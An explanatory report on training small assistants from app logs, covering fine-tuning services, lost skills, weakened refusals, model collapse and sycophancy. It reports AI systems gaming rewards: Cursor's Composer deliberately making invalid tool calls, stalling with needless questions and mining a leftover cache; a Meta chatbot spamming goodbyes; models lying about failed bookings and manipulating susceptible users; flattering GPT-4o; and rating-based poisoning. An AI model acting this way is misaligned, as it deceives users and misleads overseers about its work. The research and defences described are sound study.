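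One task was customer service for a simulated online shop, where the assistant had to follow the shop's rules and change orders in a database. After training on 332 conversations, the small models cost 4 to 15 times less per solved case than GPT-4.1, but they still solved fewer cases. This figure is the token cost divided by the number of solved cases, so the only cost it includes for a failure is the tokens used. For the lamp shop, a wrong refund could cost more than a year of answers from Luna.

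The researchers also found that filtering didn't always help. Removing GPT-4.1's failures from the training data improved the results for document search, where it had succeeded only 36% of the time. In customer service, where it had succeeded 82% of the time, Google's Gemini models did better with the failures left in. A small team with logs that are mostly successes should test whether its filter helps before spending weeks on it.

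### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

For several years, a developer could upload a file of examples to OpenAI and get a fine-tuned model without handling hardware. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates on which this service closes in stages. OpenAI closed it to new customers in May 2026. On July 2, it stopped new training for organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. On January 6, 2027, new training jobs end for all customers.

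Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. OpenAI has set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warns that OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" as soon as it announces the retirement, which can be months before the shutdown. Customers therefore need the shutdown date to know when their model will stop working. They can't download an OpenAI model's weights, so they can take only their data and tests elsewhere.

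*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Only a year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to companies, comparing it to a tailored suit rather than a store-bought one. The break-even figures support OpenAI's newer argument for small customers, but Shopify's results show that it doesn't hold for everyone. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, similarly said that a few companies now train more than ever, while most leave the model unchanged and improve the prompts, tools and tests around it.

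Developers who still want to fine-tune can use managed services for Google's Gemini or, through Amazon, Anthropic's Claude, according to Sawers. Microsoft also fine-tunes some OpenAI models, but it plans to stop running fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2027, so moving there would only be a temporary solution. An open-weight model is the more durable choice. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

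Hosted services change too. Huynh reports that in June 2026, less than a year after opening, Tinker retired all the models it had launched with, and that it raised its prices in July. But its customers can export their trained weights and run them elsewhere, as long as they also keep a copy of the original model. Before training an open model on a closed model's logged answers, a developer should check whether the closed model provider's contract allows it.

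### Forgotten skills

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new examples don't exercise. When Jesson and colleagues tested their customer-service models on airline bookings, a task they hadn't trained on, some improved slightly and others did worse than before training. This may not matter if customers never need the lost ability, but a lamp shop that trained its assistant on English emails would have a problem if the replies to its French customers got worse.

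In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that when models were trained on programming and mathematics, LoRA usually taught them less of the new skill than training all the weights did, but preserved more of their old skills. Mixing earlier examples into each new round of training also helps protect old skills. Shopify, which trains all the weights of its store-query model, uses both old and new conversations for this reason. General tests for any remaining losses add to the evaluation cost every month.

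### Weaker refusals

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless requests and answers, and the share of harmful answers it gave to 330 harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

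Some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) picked the 100 harmless examples that most resembled harmful training data in the model's internal computations. After training on these, a Llama 2 chat model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on a random selection. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems, which a developer checking a log for dangerous content would be unlikely to remove.

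These models are old, and the percentages may be very different for current ones. A small shop could still have the same problem, because support logs rarely contain dangerous requests and so give the model little practice in refusing them. After training on thousands of friendly answers about delivery, the assistant should still decline to tell a customer how to bypass the fuse in a lamp.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred examples of safe answers, about 3% of the training data, made the models considerably safer. When they added too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

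*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests another remedy, leaving the safety instructions out during training and adding them when the model goes live. This preserved more refusals than using the same instructions both times. The remedy conflicts with Shopify's finding that every difference between training and live prompts reduces accuracy, so a developer who tries it needs to test both refusals and ordinary answers.

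### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad data

Training on bad answers in one area can also change how a model behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when users in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class, so the flaws alone didn't cause it.

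Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which looks more like what a support log might contain. Up to 40% of their models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. This damage may be easy to repair, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

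The main experiments used training sets full of harmful answers, so a log with a few outdated returns rules is much less worrying than one where an assistant repeatedly told customers to ignore a hot plug. The lamp shop should have someone who knows about electricity check all its safety answers before training, and afterwards test the new model with questions unrelated to lamps.

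## What goes wrong when users' approval becomes the training target?

Training an assistant towards the answers users liked can make it worse, even if the log contains no harmful answers. Users approve of most good answers but also of some bad ones, and a thumbs-up looks the same for both. Training on approval can therefore produce sycophancy, where the assistant tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful.

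### How a small bias grows

Suppose 100 customers tell the lamp shop that a 100-watt bulb will surely be fine in a lamp made for at most 60 watts. The shop shows each of them two answers and asks which is better. One agrees and compliments the customer's taste for bright rooms, and the other warns that the lamp could overheat. Twenty-five customers check the label and choose the warning. The other 75 can't judge, and 55 of them choose the flattering answer. It wins 55 to 45, even though everyone who checked the label voted against it.

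Reinforcement learning can turn this narrow win into frequent flattery. A reward model that fits these votes scores the flattering answer 0.20 higher, the logarithm of 55/45. If the assistant flattered 20% of such customers before training, and β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, the optimally trained model flatters 65% of them. With β at 0.05, it flatters 93%, even though the customers' opinions are the same.

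Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in general, training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when the average of e^(R/β), where R is the reward, is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. High rewards dominate this average, so a few unusually popular flattering answers can be enough. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. If the assistant had flattered only one customer in 1,000, the same training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about seven in 1,000. The training does much less harm to a model that already has the right answer, for example because its instructions contain the bulb limits.

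Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't for each question. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so an average over all questions could hide both changes.

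### Do people prefer flattery?

People prefer flattery when they ask for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who got the flattering one rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also came away 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A log of such models' answers therefore contains flattery even before anyone filters the answers by approval.

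The preference for agreement is weaker in ordinary chats. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human votes on models' answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

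| Collection | Who voted | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own requests | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of this agreement is appropriate, since a good answer to a correct claim should agree with it. The 23.4 figure is the most worrying for an app developer, because Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble an app's own users. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people judging answers to their own requests favour agreement more than independent judges do, partly because they believe the mistake in their request. They haven't tested this, and the three collections also differ in other ways.

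Approval is only one source of sycophancy, and it may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from published preference data, so the result doesn't rule out that training on thumbs-ups from a live product increases sycophancy. But it suggests that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and instead fine-tune on answers users liked could still end up with a sycophantic model, because a model can also learn flattery by copying it.

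### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

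A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. For example, the main reward might score an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.7 points. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published the actual reward weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

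OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on that measure even if its answers get worse.

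The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch. They said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good metrics over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

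OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. Behavioural problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The company added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It kept training on feedback, but said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

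### Goodbyes for hearts

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn hearts, and it began saying goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. After training, the share of the chatbot's answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a small weight on hearts and 2.8% with a larger one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing.

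This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Cursor's live training

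Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with the model's work, which is harder to influence through flattery. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' sessions, adjusts all of the model's weights, and tests the new version. It releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. They don't give the starting rates or the number of users, so it's hard to say how certain the two smaller differences are.

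Composer nevertheless learned two ways to cheat. The first involved tool calls, which the model uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example adds 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

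The second trick was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so a risky edit could lower the reward but a question couldn't. Composer began to ask questions instead of trying difficult edits, and the share of answers with edits fell sharply. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants the model to ask when a request is unclear. It noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of edits stabilised.

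A support assistant could learn to do the same. If the lamp shop excluded every conversation the assistant handed over to the employee, the assistant would learn to hand over every customer who might complain.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempt in effect alerts developers to a problem they need to fix.

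Cursor's examples only partly support this argument. Monitoring revealed the needless questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention user complaints about either hack. Developers can monitor simulations too. While training the later Composer 2.5, Cursor caught the model solving a practice task by recovering deleted code from a leftover cache. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

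Meta's live test contradicts the argument more directly. Real users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers noticed the problem by reading its answers. The GPT-4o case is mixed evidence, because the small group in the A/B test liked the flattering model, but OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of releasing it to everyone.

Real users are most useful as a check when they can see the failure, as programmers can when their code doesn't run. The app also needs many users to detect small changes. If 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% brings that to 9.69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a developer needs about 140,000 conversations with each version. The lamp shop has 10,000 conversations per month, so it would need more than two years to collect enough. A rise in dissatisfaction of the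 same size would be just as hard to detect.

### Manipulating the few who can be manipulated

Some users are easier to please with bad answers than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell them apart. They started with a small Llama 3 chat model that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and judged its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using KTO, and then collected new conversations with the updated version. They did this in four settings:

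| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
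| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well in most settings. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. The simulated feedback was less realistic in some settings than in others, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge about the third.

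In the first setting, the researchers then made 98% of users give sensible feedback, leaving only 2% who would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently got the most reward because most users would not approve of harmful encouragement and the 2% would not approve of good advice. The model still did this when the descriptions of the susceptible users no longer hinted that they were gullible.

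Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. An employee who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

The obvious remedies also had limited success. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead asked users if they really wanted to travel, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

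Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and Williams and colleagues didn't test their method on people because of the cost and ethical problems. Later evidence from real conversations makes the danger more credible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for exchanges with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any kind received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Training on these ratings would reward the behaviour. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, so the data can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

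Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgment, and used the reward model to select among up to 32 answers to each. This selection barely changed how often such behaviour occurred. Broader criteria therefore seem safer than raw thumbs-ups, but they don't remove the problem. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which training on real users' approval taught a model to single out vulnerable people, so the evidence for this effect comes only from simulations.

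### Deliberate abuse

Other users mislead a model on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and users soon got it to post abuse. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research apologised for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets" two days after the launch.

Malicious ratings can do damage that is harder to notice than what went wrong with Tay. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with no special access can use ratings to plant a false claim in a model, which then repeats it to other users. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so a large volume of honest ratings on other subjects offered little protection. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, which means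 an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal the attack.

Hillel and colleagues tested the attack only on small open-weight models. False facts affected the model's choices between two given statements much more than its free answers, though insecure programming habits did carry over to free answers. A small app has less protection than a large one because, if it collects only about 100 ratings, one persistent person could supply a large share of them.

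### Defences

The most important defence is to avoid judging answers by approval alone. The lamp shop can first check answers against its written rules, then use thumbs-ups only to choose among the correct ones. Han and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a heart would count only if the answer also had a high helpfulness score, but they haven't tested it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right λ stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the bulb example, a λ of 0.20 would cancel the flattering answer's advantage, so the assistant would flatter 20% of customers, as it did before training. The method requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false claims, and the model may learn to exploit that program's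 mistakes.

A language model used as the judge can be biased too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy. They then trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them made the model agree inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The lamp shop's instructions to a judge should therefore state that correcting a customer's mistake is good service.

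The training data also needs enough cases in which the user is wrong and a good answer corrects them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend measuring how often the agreeing answer is preferred, separately for valid and invalid claims, and adjusting the mix if it is preferred too often for invalid ones. Memory of earlier chats needs its own check, because inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models when they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question.

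Before each release, the shop can ask the new model 100 questions twice, once neutrally and once with a customer's wrong opinion added, and count how often the opinion changes a correct answer. It should also judge the new version by a measure that wasn't used in training, such as product returns or an employee's blind review. General tests may miss targeted manipulation because their questions may not trigger it, so Williams and colleagues advise developers to inspect suspicious answers in the kinds of conversations the model was trained on.

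Simple counts can reveal reward hacking early. The shop could track how often the assistant asks a question, refuses, transfers a customer or says goodbye, and investigate any sudden change. It should count abandoned and failed attempts as failures instead of discarding them. When one mistake hardly affects the final reward, feedback on that specific mistake helps. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where the model called the wrong tool, and trains the model to shift its probabilities for that step only.

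The shop can guard against deliberate abuse by accepting ratings only from customers with a real order, limiting how many each person contributes, and looking into any burst of ratings on one subject. It should add a highly rated answer to the training set only if any new factual claims in it match the shop's own documents. It should also keep the previous version of the model ready to restore.

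## Does training on model-generated text make models worse?

If a company trains each new version of its assistant on the previous version's logged answers, each version learns partly from the errors and habits of the one before. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over successive models. Researchers have reliably produced collapse by training each model only on its predecessor's output. They have mostly avoided it by keeping the original data in the training set, although some variety may still be lost.

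### How rare cases disappear

Collapse can start with chance alone. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to the lamp shop is about dimmer switches. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 imaginary requests, and the shop trains the next model on them. Each request has a 99.9% chance of being about something else, so the chance that none of them mentions a dimmer is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

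If that happens, the next model's training data has no dimmer questions and, in this simplified picture, the model will never write one. Later models can't recover the topic, because each learns only from the one before it. If the sample instead contains two dimmer questions, the next model writes them twice as often as it should, and the following sample is drawn at that wrong rate. These errors compound, and the chance that the topic has vanished rises to 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

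In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the loss of such rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. Besides sampling error, they say collapse can come from a model that is too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to numbers with two peaks, or from biases in the training procedure. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

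### How a bell curve narrows

Sampling error also shrinks the spread of the data. Take 100 random numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, take 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The spread of each curve is its variance, the average squared distance from the centre. The 100 numbers always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance is on average only 99% of the previous one. With n numbers per round, the average variance after t rounds is

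(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance.

When n and t are both 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so about 37% of the variance remains. With 10,000 numbers per round instead, 99% would remain.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance, which makes each estimate right on average. But the correction doesn't prevent collapse. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis in mathematics, Ott (2025) proves that with a fixed sample size the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Its average over all possible runs never changes, because the curve becomes very wide in a few of them. In a typical run of the example, only about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore recommends judging collapse by what happens in a single run, since a developer trains only one series of models.

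### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model-generated text using OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and continued this way for nine generations.

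The team measured perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens a model treats as equally likely at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the original articles reduced perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Training on generated text, with none of the original articles, then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. These models also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

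The decline is easier to see in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled text about churches. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalising repetition during generation didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

This experiment shows that fine-tuned models can deteriorate within a few rounds, but its conditions made deterioration more likely. The model was tiny, and the team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual wording from the first round. Even after perplexity rose by 28 points, it was 62, far better than the model's 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned part of the task from generated text.

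### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away all their old data before training a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

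When newly generated stories replaced the earlier data, every model's error on the original test stories rose from round to round, but when they were added to the earlier data, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of data explains only part of the difference, because models trained on equally many stories, all newly generated, still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so even the "real" data was synthetic, and the experiment measured how far the models drifted from their starting data rather than from human writing.

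Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the error in a much simpler case, linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples added per round, and σ² the variance of the random noise in the generated answers. The expected error after n rounds is

with replacement: c × n

with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

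where c = σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the error after the first round. The difference comes from dilution. With accumulation, the data from round i is only a fraction 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far, and the squared error it adds shrinks to 1/i². The table gives the error as a multiple of c.

| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
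|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest data, always the same amount | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Only the newest data, in growing amounts | About 2.9 | About 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | At most 1.64 |

Even with accumulation, the error rose, though slowly, in a test with models that generate pictures of faces, and later models no longer produced details such as glasses.

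### Harm from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They proved, also for a form of regression, that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can eventually stop improving the model. They also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although very large ones may reduce it again.

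More data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the lamp shop estimates its usual delivery time by averaging its records. The true average is four days, and 99% of the records reflect that, but in the other 1% a model has written 14 days. The estimate will be 4.1 days whether the shop has a thousand such records or a million. This flaw is real, but an error of a tenth of a day is much smaller than most people would imagine when they hear that a model has collapsed.

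### Eight meanings of collapse

The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. For *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, sometimes several in the same paper.

| What counts as collapse | What it could mean for the lamp shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| The average error rises catastrophically | Most answers become useless |
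| The average error rises at all | 6% of answers are wrong instead of 5% |
| The average error grows without limit | New versions keep getting worse and never level off |
| Variety falls to zero | Every customer gets the same reply |
| The benefit of more data changes | Doubling the training set no longer reduces errors |
| Distinct kinds of data vanish or blend together | The assistant mixes up the rules for returns and repairs |
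| Rare cases vanish | The assistant can't answer dimmer questions any more |
| Invented material appears | The assistant describes lamps that don't exist |

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In an earlier study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Its researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues point out a similar pattern in the 2023 version of the Wikipedia experiment, where perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

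The two mathematical results are also compatible, because a model's error can have both an upper and a lower limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error has an upper limit when data accumulates, and Dohmatob and colleagues proved that synthetic data can stop the error from falling below a certain level.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or endless rise in average error as long as developers keep their real data and improve its quality. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. Schaeffer also led the accumulation experiments, so this assessment isn't neutral. The forecast covers only pretraining on web text, not fine-tuning.

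They also ask how long collapse would take. In the simplified picture with the dimmer questions, the expected time until only one kind of text is left grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples per round and two equally common kinds of text, that time is about 1,400 rounds, or more than a century of monthly retraining. Rare cases can disappear in the first round, so losing rare requests is a more immediate concern for a small developer than total collapse.

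### One round at large scale

The largest experiment on whether a small share of synthetic text harms real language models had mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a model rewrote web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers. For the second, a model wrote new textbook chapters from little more than keywords.

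With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same test error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook chapters was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote text into better training data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

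These results contradict the idea that synthetic text always makes a model worse. They don't show that repeated training is safe, because Kang and colleagues trained each model for only one round. The researchers also compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning up bad pages. A shop whose employees already write clear replies would gain less from that cleanup.

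The difference between the two kinds of synthetic text may still be useful to an app developer. A rewritten page takes its content from something a person wrote, while a generated textbook chapter takes most of its content from the model. By analogy, a support answer based on the shop's returns policy is probably safer training material than one the assistant wrote from memory, but the study didn't include dialogues.

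### Models that learn from one another

Most experiments on collapse follow a single line of models, but an app's training data may come from several. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw each model as a point, with an arrow to every model that learns from its output. A source of human data is a point with no incoming arrows, and so is a model that is no longer updated, because its errors stay fixed.

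Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error much larger than the one a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. They prove that collapse depends on which sources feed into a model's training, directly or through other models. If two shops train their assistants only on each other's answers, both models drift further from the truth with each round because they have no stable source of data. If a third shop mixes their answers with its own human data, its model collapses too, because the unstable pair keeps adding errors. But if the first two shops also use human data, none of the three models collapses. A model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if that text comes from a model with a stable source.

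The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, and the experiments used simulated data and small images, not chatbots. An outside dataset can be risky for a small developer even when the developer's own data is good. Answers from a fixed, known model version are a safer starting point than answers from a model that keeps retraining on its own output. A separate risk is that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher.

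### What changes with an app's logs

An app's log fits neither the replacement setting nor the usual accumulation setting. In the lamp shop's log, customers write new requests every month, and only the answers are synthetic. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their training, the models wrote complete stories. Shumailov and colleagues started each answer from human text, but used the same text in every round.

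New customer requests keep rare topics in the data. If one request in 1,000 is about dimmers and the shop logs 1,000 requests per month, there is a 37% chance that a given month has none. But each month's requests don't depend on the previous month's sample, so the chance of seeing none in five months is only 0.37⁵, or 0.7%. If a model writes the requests instead, the topic has a 73% chance of disappearing for good within five rounds. New requests offer less protection if customers with unusual questions get bad answers and stop using the assistant.

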